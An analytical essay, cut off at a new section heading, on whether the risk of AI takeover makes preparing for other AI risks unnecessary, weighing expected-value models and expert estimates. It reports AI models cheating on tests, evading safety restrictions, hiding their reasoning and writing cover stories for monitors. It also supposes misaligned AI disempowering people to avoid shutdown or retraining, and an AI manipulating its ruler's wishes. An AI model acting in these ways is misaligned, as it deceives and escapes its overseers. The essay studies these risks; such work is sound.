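# Does the risk of misaligned superintelligence make other AI risks moot?

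## What is the argument, and what is it an objection to?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The leading AI companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about what everyone else should do in the meantime. Some want governments and researchers to prepare for many dangers, including dictatorship, new weapons, mass unemployment, and the mistreatment of AI systems that may be conscious. Others think the only danger that deserves serious preparation is that a superintelligence will pursue aims nobody wanted and take control of the world. They argue that if this happens, the other problems will no longer matter, and if it doesn't, people will have a superintelligence to help with them.

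We can only guess how far such a system would exceed human ability, but some writers have offered benchmarks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set a fairly low one in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and can run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has spent two decades studying how to control such systems, sets a higher minimum in *The Problem*: a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed.

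Many people expect superintelligence to arrive through an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI capability once AI does most AI research and each better system speeds up work on the next. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. They argue that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

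An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting it until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims into it directly, so a model that behaves well under observation may still have aims that would show only when it had a real chance to act on them. AI takeover is the outcome in which misaligned AI gains lasting control over the world's future, whether or not humans survive. Takeover would not require malice, because resources and control help with almost any goal and humans currently hold most of both.

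### What broad preparedness covers

Broad preparedness means preparing now for the whole range of problems that advanced AI may bring, not only AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for it mainly because of how fast change could come. They imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Institutions built for slower change would face decisions that important one after another, so they should do some of the thinking beforehand.

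AI takeover is first on their list of challenges. A related challenge is human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI they control to seize lasting, near-total power. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them; an automated army and civil service that followed every order would end that dependence. The list also includes destructive technologies: engineered pathogens, far larger nuclear arsenals, and armed drones so small that one for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Competition could make all of this worse by rewarding whichever country or company cuts the most corners on safety.

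Some of the challenges concern permanence. Lock-in happens when a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes practically impossible to reverse. A regime could lock in its power by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and replenishing its whole workforce from that copy indefinitely. Space raises a similar problem, since the first country or company to claim resources beyond Earth could come to dominate the others without using force. AI systems may also turn out to have interests that matter morally. Nobody knows how to tell whether they do, and the obvious remedies could backfire. If each AI instance had one vote, for example, most political power would go to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest.

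Other items could turn out well or badly. AI could check facts and forecast events better than any human, or it could argue skillfully for any falsehood on request, and people might respond by refusing to believe even sound arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse group these possibilities under epistemic disruption. An intelligence explosion could also create enormous wealth without spreading it, and Forethought's summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists distributing that wealth fairly among the things to prepare for. The last item on the list is challenges that nobody has thought of yet.

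MacAskill and Moorhouse call these developments "grand challenges", but define the term more broadly than it sounds. A development counts if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people working together for the best outcome. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 percent of all resources could qualify.

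That threshold is low enough that the items on the list can differ greatly in importance. Suppose that takeover is as bad as extinction, that the future is otherwise worth half the ideal, and that good decisions could remove a one-in-ten chance of takeover. The stakes are then 5 percent of the scale, fifty times what the definition requires. So a person could accept every item on the list and still think that one matters far more than the others.

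The objection is aimed at the kind of preparation MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, which is mostly unglamorous. They want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and governments to change the rules that keep civil servants in sensitive posts from using the best AI models. They also want early work on AI tools for forecasting and fact-checking, and on the law covering digital beings and property in space.

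### The objection and its premises

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which they describe as common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, either humanity fails to align AI and loses power for good, or it succeeds and then uses AI to solve its other problems. The view is about how the future could go, but at the start of their fifth section they consider an objection that applies similar reasoning to what people should do now. A sceptic could object that many of the challenges they list will arise only after superintelligence exists. If it is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and the other challenges "won't be relevant", and if it is aligned, people can use it to deal with them. The sceptic concludes that nobody needs to prepare now for anything except alignment.

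Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Most of the other challenges will arise only after superintelligence exists.
2. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and the other challenges will cease to matter (the mootness claim).
3. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve the other challenges (the delegation claim).
4. So alignment is the only challenge that anyone needs to prepare for now.

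The risk of human takeover shows how the mootness claim is supposed to work. A would-be dictator who builds a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) could not use it to rule the world. In MIRI's phrase, "the ASI has you", whether the builder is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Safeguards against a coup would therefore guard against something that would fail anyway.

The delegation claim is intuitively appealing in its own right. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If such a thing is a few years off, a committee that spends those years drafting rules for asteroid mining can seem to be doing work that AI could soon do much faster.

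The argument's strength is that its two claims together cover both outcomes, takeover and no takeover, and imply that early work on other problems is wasted in either case. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 5 percent should therefore reach the same conclusion as someone who puts it at 95 percent, provided they accept both claims. Without the delegation claim, early work may be useful if takeover does not happen, and the dispute becomes about how likely that is.

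The argument has logical gaps, whatever the evidence shows. The sceptic in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper reasons that because "many" challenges will arise late, we don't need to prepare for any of them, which doesn't follow for the ones that arise early. They make this point themselves, and add that some remedies work only if people start on them before superintelligence arrives. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence will either be misaligned and take over, or be aligned and solve our problems. But an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is not misaligned in the sense defined above, and it would do little to help the tyrant's subjects.

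### Undoing, value and priority

In conversation, people often shorten this argument to something like "if we get alignment wrong, nothing else matters". That sentence can mean three different things. The first is the conditional claim that if alignment fails, the failure undoes work on other problems. The second is that work on other problems is worth little. The third is that nearly all effort should go into preventing AI takeover. This last claim is the takeover-first view, and it is very different from the conditional one.

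Suppose a treaty that would stop any government from using AI to carry out a coup is worth 100 units if no AI takeover happens and nothing if one does. Its expected value is 80 if the chance of takeover is 20 percent, and 5 if the chance is 95 percent. The conditional is true in both cases, so the treaty's low value in the second case comes from the high chance of takeover, not from the conditional. The delegation claim could also make the treaty worth little. If an aligned superintelligence could arrange an equally good treaty later, negotiating one today has close to zero value at either probability.

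Moving from value to priorities requires comparing how tractable the problems are, or how much a unit of extra effort improves the outcome. Someone might put the chance of takeover at 95 percent and also believe that no available effort would change it. For that person, the treaty is still the better use of money, even though it is worth little. The comparison can also favour takeover work when the treaty is worth a lot. If the chance of takeover is 20 percent and the next million dollars would do ten times as much good in alignment research as in diplomacy, it should go to alignment research. This doesn't settle whether nearly all the money should go there, because the easiest gains usually come first and the tenfold advantage may shrink as the budget grows.

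Another reason to distrust the short route is that other catastrophes could also undo work on alignment. An engineered pandemic that ended civilisation next year would make every alignment paper useless, yet hardly anyone concludes that nearly all effort should go into preventing pandemics. If the power to undo other work were enough to make a risk the top priority, every sufficiently large catastrophe would be the top priority at once.

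So the takeover-first view needs more than the conditional, which is the part people find easiest to accept. It also needs the delegation claim, a very high chance of takeover, or good reason to think that effort against takeover achieves much more than effort elsewhere. In any case it needs a modest version of the tractability claim, since preventing takeover can't be the best use of effort if effort makes no difference to it.

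### Why the objection matters, and who argues each side

Most people who resist preparing for advanced AI expect progress to stall or the dangers to be milder than advertised. Someone who raises the present objection can accept that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, with a real prospect of permanent dictatorship and weapons that could kill most people alive. They can agree that these problems are as serious as anyone claims and still deny that anybody should be preparing for them. More evidence of how bad a dictatorship would be would not answer their objection.

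Evidence that AI will be extremely powerful may strengthen the argument. A more capable superintelligence could more surely overpower people if misaligned, and could solve more of their problems if aligned. So opponents of MacAskill and Moorhouse can also cite the pair's main reason for urgency, the prospect of a century of progress in a decade.

The best-known advocates of the takeover-first view rely much more on probability than on delegation. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two senior figures at MIRI, argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. It sees little value in a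 plan that begins with an aligned superintelligence, because it thinks nobody is close to knowing how to make one.

People with more moderate estimates of takeover risk can reach a similar conclusion, but only by relying on the delegation claim. Their reasoning resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for broad preparedness. They accept that there are reasonable arguments for takeover as the default outcome if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it, and they think the risk gets much less attention than it should. But they object to focusing only on takeover, and write that a "single-issue voter on AI" is probably making a mistake.

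Amodei, who works at a company that builds the technology, also takes a wide view. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers five areas: public safety, tax and the economy, scientific innovation, state power, and geopolitics. Loss of control is one of four risks that he thinks outside testers should check for in the most powerful models, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

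The two sides disagree most clearly about jobs. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, and also thinks that AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away. If both forecasts are right, much of the disruption will come after such AI arrives, when, on the takeover-first view, employment policy will be either irrelevant or handled by AI. Amodei still wants wage insurance and tax incentives against layoffs.

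## Why do some people think takeover is likely enough to override everything else?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that if any group builds a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

*IABIED Book Review*, written for readers of the forum LessWrong, divides the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into four claims: intelligence is powerful enough to transform or destroy the world, people will probably build a superintelligence this century, aligning it is extremely difficult, and a misaligned one would kill everyone. The reviewer accepts the first, second and fourth claims and treats the difficulty of alignment as the real dispute. But the fourth claim also has serious critics, and the argument that other AI risks are moot depends on something like it.

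### Training may miss its target

Many different aims can produce the same behaviour. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to play a video game called CoinRun and rewarded it for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI kept running to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the training favoured the aim the researchers intended.

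Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to value things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sweet food and sex, rather than valuing descendants above everything else. With better technology, people now make calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. By analogy, an AI's aims might visibly depart from the intended ones only once it is capable enough to have new options.

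The CoinRun researchers could have fixed their problem by putting the coin somewhere different each time. More varied training should help with larger systems too, but it can't easily cover the most important case, a real chance to seize the world, because developers couldn't retrain a superintelligence that had taken it. They can simulate such a chance, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise the simulation.

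*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how someone can be confident about something so poorly understood. You don't need to know the winning number to be confident that your ticket will lose. On this view, only a tiny fraction of possible aims are compatible with human survival, and current training is too imprecise to produce one of them.

The comparison works only if training resembles a random draw, and in CoinRun it didn't. The AI learned an aim that fitted everything it had seen and was fairly close to the intended one. Examples like this are good evidence that training can produce the wrong aim, but much weaker evidence that the aim will be so far off that the AI kills everyone.

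Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with most human values could still create a future worth little. For example, it might share every human value except the value of conscious experience, and fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

### Nobody gets a second try

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to fields where that is hard: launching a space probe, which no mechanic can reach afterwards; running a nuclear reactor; and securing a computer against people who will search for any flaw. A superintelligence could itself search for flaws.

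*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a misaligned AI would have an incentive to disempower people because they would otherwise try to shut it down or retrain it. It might do so suddenly, for instance with weapons more powerful than any that people control. Many alignment researchers worry more about a slower route, in which society comes to depend on millions or billions of copies of the AI and people gradually lose control.

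The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says people have meaningful control of an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could not keep these powers over a superintelligence, because they would be in a contest with something faster and better at strategy, and would lose however the contest began.

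Aguirre argues that even perfect alignment would not keep people in control, and concludes that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Speed alone might make human control impractical. If an AI works 50 times as fast as a person, which is within the range that Amodei expects, it can do about a year's work in the week a cabinet spends reviewing one decision. The ministers can either approve decisions without proper review or give up most of what makes the system useful.

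Besides AI takeover, this conclusion covers an aligned superintelligence that nobody could override. That would not be a takeover, because the system would still be pursuing aims that people had chosen, but its builders would not be in charge of it either.

### Would a dictator need alignment too?

People who worry most about misalignment tend to worry less about humans using superintelligence to seize power, because a would-be dictator couldn't control a misaligned superintelligence either. They often add that a lasting dictatorship would require alignment nearly as good as a good future would.

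Suppose first that the system obeys the literal wording of the ruler's orders. The ruler tells it to make the country impossible to invade, and it kills everyone in the neighbouring countries. The ruler can forbid that, but no list of exceptions is complete. Sooner or later the system has to choose between plans that all satisfy the orders, and it may choose one that kills the ruler.

So the ruler builds a system that follows the intent behind orders and knows not to kill the neighbours. It would still need to know how much risk of nuclear war and how many civilian deaths the ruler would accept. It could ask about every such trade-off, which would take a great deal of time, or it could predict the answers. Some consequences would horrify the ruler only once they happened. Other answers would depend on how the system phrased the question, so it could steer the ruler towards whichever answer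 was easier to satisfy. The ruler might also give an order in anger and regret it by morning. A system that always obeyed would destroy things the ruler cared about, but one that was willing to reshape the ruler's wishes could end up controlling the ruler.

To avoid this, the AI would have to serve what the ruler would want after careful thought, and protect the ruler's ability to think. Yudkowsky calls the version of this aim that includes everyone "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Anyone who could build an AI that served one person this way would have done most of the work of building one that served everyone. According to this argument, until someone can build such an AI, the ruler either dies with everyone else or rules in name only.

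The argument shows that it's hard to get perfect service from a superintelligence, but a dictatorship doesn't need perfect service. Regimes have lasted for decades while officials misread their leaders' wishes. The argument works only if small errors grow into fatal ones when a superintelligence acts on them. If the ruler could survive small errors, other people might too, which would also weaken the case for extinction.

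Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to a good future as well as to dictatorship. Both are unlikely if alignment is hard and become possible once somebody solves it. The outcome then depends largely on whom the builders choose to serve. The argument also doesn't cover dictators who rely on AI too weak to take over by itself.

### Obedience may be easier than good values

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on LessWrong, defends the middle option. It argues that the first human-level AI systems will probably follow their owners' instructions, partly because this seems easier than giving an AI good values. If AI improves slowly enough, people can notice mistakes and correct them. The people who run AI projects also have a motive to choose obedient AI, because they like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's.

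According to the post, extinction or permanent dictatorship could still follow even if every AI did as its owner asked. Several governments or companies could each own an obedient AI that can improve itself, and any of them could order it to hide, grow stronger and strike first. Decent owners would hesitate, so the most ruthless might win.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that training has to instil obedience like any other aim. An AI that aims to do what the operator asks can look identical to one that aims to earn the operator's approval, until the second finds another way to earn it. Corrections help only while the AI accepts them. So the disagreement is partly about how fast AI improves, because slower improvement lets people catch more mistakes while they can still correct them.

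### A near miss might be survivable

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes several steps of the case, starting with the idea that advanced AI will pursue goals single-mindedly. A system that always did whatever best served one goal would have reason to control everything. But she argues that an AI could make Walmart more profitable the way a good executive would, without considering whether to manipulate every shopper's brain. Companies might prefer such systems, because single-minded ones cause nasty surprises. Many useful goals, such as winning a timed chess game, are also short-term, so a system pursuing them would have no use for a fifty-year plan.

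Grace also doubts that human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests. She notes that a face without a nose looks terrible, but AI image generators rarely leave out the nose. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, its errors may be no larger than the differences between decent people. But she grants that an AI might understand its situation and only act as though it had the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything, and good behaviour in training would be poor evidence that they were good.

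Her third argument is that people owe most of their power to society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat smarter than any individual would therefore be far from a match for humanity, especially if people denied it money and legal rights.

That is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman system could quickly conquer the world, but it is weaker against the systems Amodei describes. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people, or a hundred Manhattan Projects. Grace herself thinks AI would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity knows. Her argument is a reason to expect more time and warning, but it doesn't show that people would stay in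 control.

### What the newest models do

The best evidence on whether training works comes from companies' current models, and it is worrying, although much of it is secondhand. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

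Two of the problems are directly relevant to the case for takeover. First, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. This is the CoinRun problem in a more capable system. Second, to oversee models, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Mills's sources described advanced models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

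The second problem matters more for Grace's argument, because her exception would look like deceptive reasoning. It also counts against the hope that obedience will come easily. Still, a model that cheats on a test may have no goals beyond the test. The sources gave no rates, so we can't tell from them how common the behaviour is. Researchers did catch at least some of it, but in models that don't yet surpass people in virtually every field, and one researcher feared that smarter models would "be able to trick us successfully".

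Some insiders told Mills that the problem is fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

### What people estimate

Estimates of the danger are hard to compare because people are answering different questions. Some estimate the chance of extinction, in which everyone dies. Others estimate the chance of disempowerment, in which people lose control of the future but may survive, or of any AI catastrophe, which could include a pandemic that terrorists cause with AI's help. Some estimates also assume that very advanced AI exists, while others include the chance that nobody builds it. For example, if takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence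 has a 50 percent chance of arriving, then a 10 percent overall chance of takeover means a 20 percent chance if superintelligence arrives.

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues in the previous year, and gave random subsets of them different versions of some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains newer forecasts, from May and June 2026. Its expert panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

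| Outcome | Assumption | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% | Grace and colleagues, 1,321 answers |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | None | 10% | 19.4% | Grace and colleagues, 661 answers |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | None | 5% | 14.4% | Grace and colleagues, 655 answers |
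| Long-run impact is extremely bad, for example extinction | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 5% | 9% | Grace and colleagues, 2,704 answers |
| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% | Not given | Forecasting Research Institute, experts |
| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% | Not given | Forecasting Research Institute, experts |

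The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made it easier to imagine. Estimates that depend this much on wording are a rough guide at best.

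The researchers' other forecasts also give reason for caution. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as those on the Millennium Prize list, within about 27 years. Three years later, as Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list. Many of the researchers expected much slower progress than has occurred, though this doesn't show that they underestimated the chance of takeover.

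Only 15 percent of the people contacted took part. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which reduces one concern about bias. Expertise is also a concern, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. People who know those ideas well may give better estimates, but they may also have studied them because they were already worried.

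Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who attended a Harvard event about the risk gave a median answer of 40 to 60 percent before it began. Their question was close to the one in the first row of the table, but it added the word "unimpeded", and they answered more than two years later.

The 2026 forecasts include mass deaths from war or terrorism if AI is the direct cause, but leave out a takeover in which most people live, so they aren't estimates of the chance of takeover itself. If progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15 percent by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. They also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That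 would be much less severe than extinction, but it shows that these experts don't see mass death as the only serious danger.

Prominent individuals disagree widely about the risk. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects estimates between these extremes. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, gave a 20 percent chance in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic". Amodei has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could also cover a takeover by humans.

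Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recently put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. An Anthropic safety researcher put it above 10 percent for the next ten years alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

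MIRI's estimate of over 90 percent is conditional on governments not responding aggressively, so it isn't directly comparable with any of these. The surveys also don't cover the question Yudkowsky and Soares answer, which is how likely takeover would be if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods. But most estimates from people who take the danger seriously are between 5 and 25 percent, and at those odds the probability of takeover isn't enough on its own to support the takeover-first view.

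## How far does a given chance of takeover reduce the value of other work?

In the earlier treaty example, a 20 percent chance of takeover made other work 20 percent less valuable. That example left out how good the future would be without a takeover, which determines how much preventing one is worth.

### Survival times flourishing

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), Will MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell offer a simple model that includes this. They separate futures in which an existential catastrophe happens this century from futures in which it doesn't. The expected value of the future is then the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of the future if people avoid it, plus the chance of catastrophe times the value of the future after one. They define a catastrophe as something that practically guarantees a near-worthless future, so the last part is close to zero.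 That leaves:

Expected value ≈ S × F

S, for surviving, is the chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if the catastrophe is avoided until then. MacAskill and Trammell measure value as a percentage of a "best feasible future", one so good that they would put the chance of anything better at only 1 in 10,000. A future is near-worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They also assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving later centuries, so they leave it out of the comparison.

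Suppose survival (S) is 80 percent and flourishing (F) is 10 percent, so the future is worth S × F, or 8 percent of the ideal. Raising S by one percentage point brings that to 8.1 percent, while raising F by one point brings it to 8.8 percent, a gain eight times as large. In general, raising F by x adds Sx to the value of the future, while raising S by x adds Fx.

Suppose AI takeover is the only possible catastrophe and always leaves a near-worthless future. S is then one minus the chance of takeover, and work that improves flourishing is worth S times what it would be if takeover were impossible. The mootness claim is true in this model, since F counts for nothing after a takeover, but other work loses all its value only if takeover is certain.

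| Chance of takeover | Value of one point of flourishing, in points of total value | Worth compared with a point of survival, if F is 10% | Worth compared with a point of survival, if F is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 9.9 times | 1.98 times |
| 10% | 0.90 | 9 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5 times | Equal |
| 90% | 0.10 | Equal | 0.2 times |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 times | 0.02 times |

Disagreements about the chance of takeover matter much more at the high end of the table. Someone who moves from 5 to 25 percent should cut their estimate of the value of other work by about a fifth, but someone who moves from 90 to 99 percent should cut it by nine-tenths. The comparison with survival also depends on F, because survival is worth less when the future is worth less. MacAskill and Trammell think F is probably low. Whether it is depends partly on whether futures tend to be either nearly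 ideal or nearly worthless.

S differs somewhat from the chance that humans stay in charge. In a note to his repost of the text, MacAskill (2026) says that some AI takeovers and some human coups count as failing to survive, and so lower S, while others only lower F. He finds this division unintuitive but couldn't think of a better one. The classic takeover, in which essentially all value is lost, does at least count as failing to survive.

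There are reasons to discount early work besides the chance of takeover. Some problems, such as who owns resources in deep space, will arrive late in an intelligence explosion, when AI will do more of the work and plans that people made years earlier may no longer fit. Forethought accepts that this often calls for a large discount, but argues that early work can still be very valuable even after a 90 percent discount. Someone who applies that discount and also puts the chance of takeover at 20 percent should multiply the value of early work by 0.1 and then by 0.8, so the chance of takeover lowers the remaining value only from 10 percent to 8 percent of the original.

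### The wedding and the mission to Mars

In March 2025, Fin Moorhouse debated this with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, in comments on the forum post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Colbourn objected that takeover "trumps all the others because it is the default outcome". Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks takeover is overwhelmingly likely should focus on preventing it, but he denied that a problem deserves nearly all the effort just because failing at it would undo everything else. He argued that a car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, but this doesn't justify spending almost the whole wedding budget on car safety.

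Colbourn replied that the analogy was bad because crashes are unlikely. He suggested instead a couple who probably can't be together because one of them is joining a mission to Mars that half the engineers and scientists on the guest list think is a death trap. He argued that this couple should spend their entire wedding budget trying to stop the launch.

The Mars version is persuasive partly because the danger is so high and partly because readers easily assume that money could stop the launch. If the space agency ignored all lobbying, the couple would do better to hold the wedding sooner.

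Moorhouse said he had meant only the abstract point and didn't think takeover was as unlikely as a car crash. In a later reply he called current work on preventing takeover "embarrassingly inadequate", though he thought people would probably avoid a full takeover.

Colbourn also objected, more convincingly, that preventing takeover would make the other work redundant, just as takeover would. He puts the chance of takeover at about 90 percent if someone builds superintelligence, and thinks the only workable way to prevent takeover is not to build it. Moorhouse granted that this made sense.

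If Colbourn is right, a given chance of takeover reduces the value of other work by more than the table shows, because the table assumes that this work is equally useful in every future without a takeover. Suppose the chance of takeover is 60 percent, and governments have banned superintelligence in three-quarters of the remaining futures. Rules for dividing up other star systems might then be useful in only 10 percent of futures, not 40 percent.

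But this applies only to problems that superintelligence itself would create. A ban on superintelligence could still allow AI good enough to help a general carry out a coup or to replace many office workers. Colbourn also accepts that the other problems would become relevant if people later found a safe way to build superintelligence, or collectively decided to take the remaining risk.

### How much risk does effort remove?

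Moorhouse also tried to show that the disagreement was less stark than it looked. He compared a pessimist who puts the chance of takeover at 60 percent with an optimist who puts it at 1 percent. If takeover work and other work are equally tractable and neglected, he wrote, the pessimist should think takeover work is 60 times as important as the optimist does, and other work about 0.4 times as important, because the pessimist sees a 40 percent chance of no takeover and the optimist a 99 percent chance. Colbourn redid the calculation with the pessimist at 90 percent and got 90 times and 0.1 times.

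The 0.4 follows directly from the survival and flourishing model. The 60 also depends on the assumption that a given amount of effort removes the same share of the risk however large the risk is. If a research programme removes a tenth of the risk, the pessimist expects it to lower the chance of takeover by 6 percentage points and the optimist expects 0.1 points, so the pessimist values it 60 times as much. But if it lowers the chance by half a percentage point in either case, they should value it equally.

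How differently the pessimist and the optimist would divide money depends heavily on how effort reduces the risk of takeover. If effort removes a fixed share of the risk, the pessimist gives takeover work about 150 times as much weight relative to other work as the optimist does (60 divided by 0.4). If effort removes a fixed number of percentage points, the pessimist gives it only about 2.5 times as much. For someone who puts the risk at 90 percent, as Colbourn does, the figures are about 890 and 10.

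Both assumptions can be reasonable. Better computer security might block a certain fraction of the ways an AI could escape, which would remove a fixed share of the risk. An extra year of alignment research might instead lower the risk by the same number of percentage points for the pessimist and the optimist. Suppose the extra year helps only if alignment is slightly too hard to solve without it. The two could agree on the chance of that and still disagree about the chance that alignment is far harder.

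Effort could also improve the odds of avoiding takeover by a fixed proportion. If the chance of takeover starts at 60 percent, improving those odds by a tenth raises the chance of avoiding it by 2.3 percentage points. If it starts at 99 percent, the gain is only about 0.1 points, roughly the same as if it starts at 1 percent. Other work also loses value as takeover becomes more likely, so work to prevent takeover is still worth more relative to other work at 99 percent than at 60 percent, but only by about 70 percent. On this assumption, extreme pessimism adds little to the case for the takeover-first view.

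Forethought makes a similar choice when it compares the size of the two problems, and prefers to compare the gains from removing the same share of each. If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, removing 1 percent of the risk raises S by 0.2 points, while removing 1 percent of the shortfall in flourishing raises F by 0.9 points. The increase in F then adds 36 times as much value as the increase in S. If each factor rose by one point instead, the increase in F would add eight times as much. Across the values of S and F that Forethought considers reasonable, the ratio for equal shares runs from 1.9 to 9,801.

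But those values of S never fall below 65 percent. If S is 10 percent and F is 50 percent, removing 1 percent of the risk is worth nine times as much as removing 1 percent of the shortfall in flourishing. Whichever method people use, the lower of the two factors offers the larger gain. Forethought is also much less sure about tractability than about size. It guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and says that if its case fails, tractability is probably the reason.

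Forethought also argues for giving less weight to survival because the futures that people rescue may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. F averages 10 percent. But if people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the badly run world. The expected F is then 1.9 percent, so survival work is worth about a fifth of what it would be if F were 10 percent.

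That calculation also assumes that effort removes the same share of the risk in both worlds. If it removes the same number of percentage points in each, it is equally likely to prevent takeover in either world, and the 10 percent average is correct. The correlation could also run the other way. If it's possible to get far more intelligence out of a given amount of computing power, takeover is more likely, but a future without takeover might also be richer. Forethought finds this less convincing but calls the question debatable.

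### Dividing a budget

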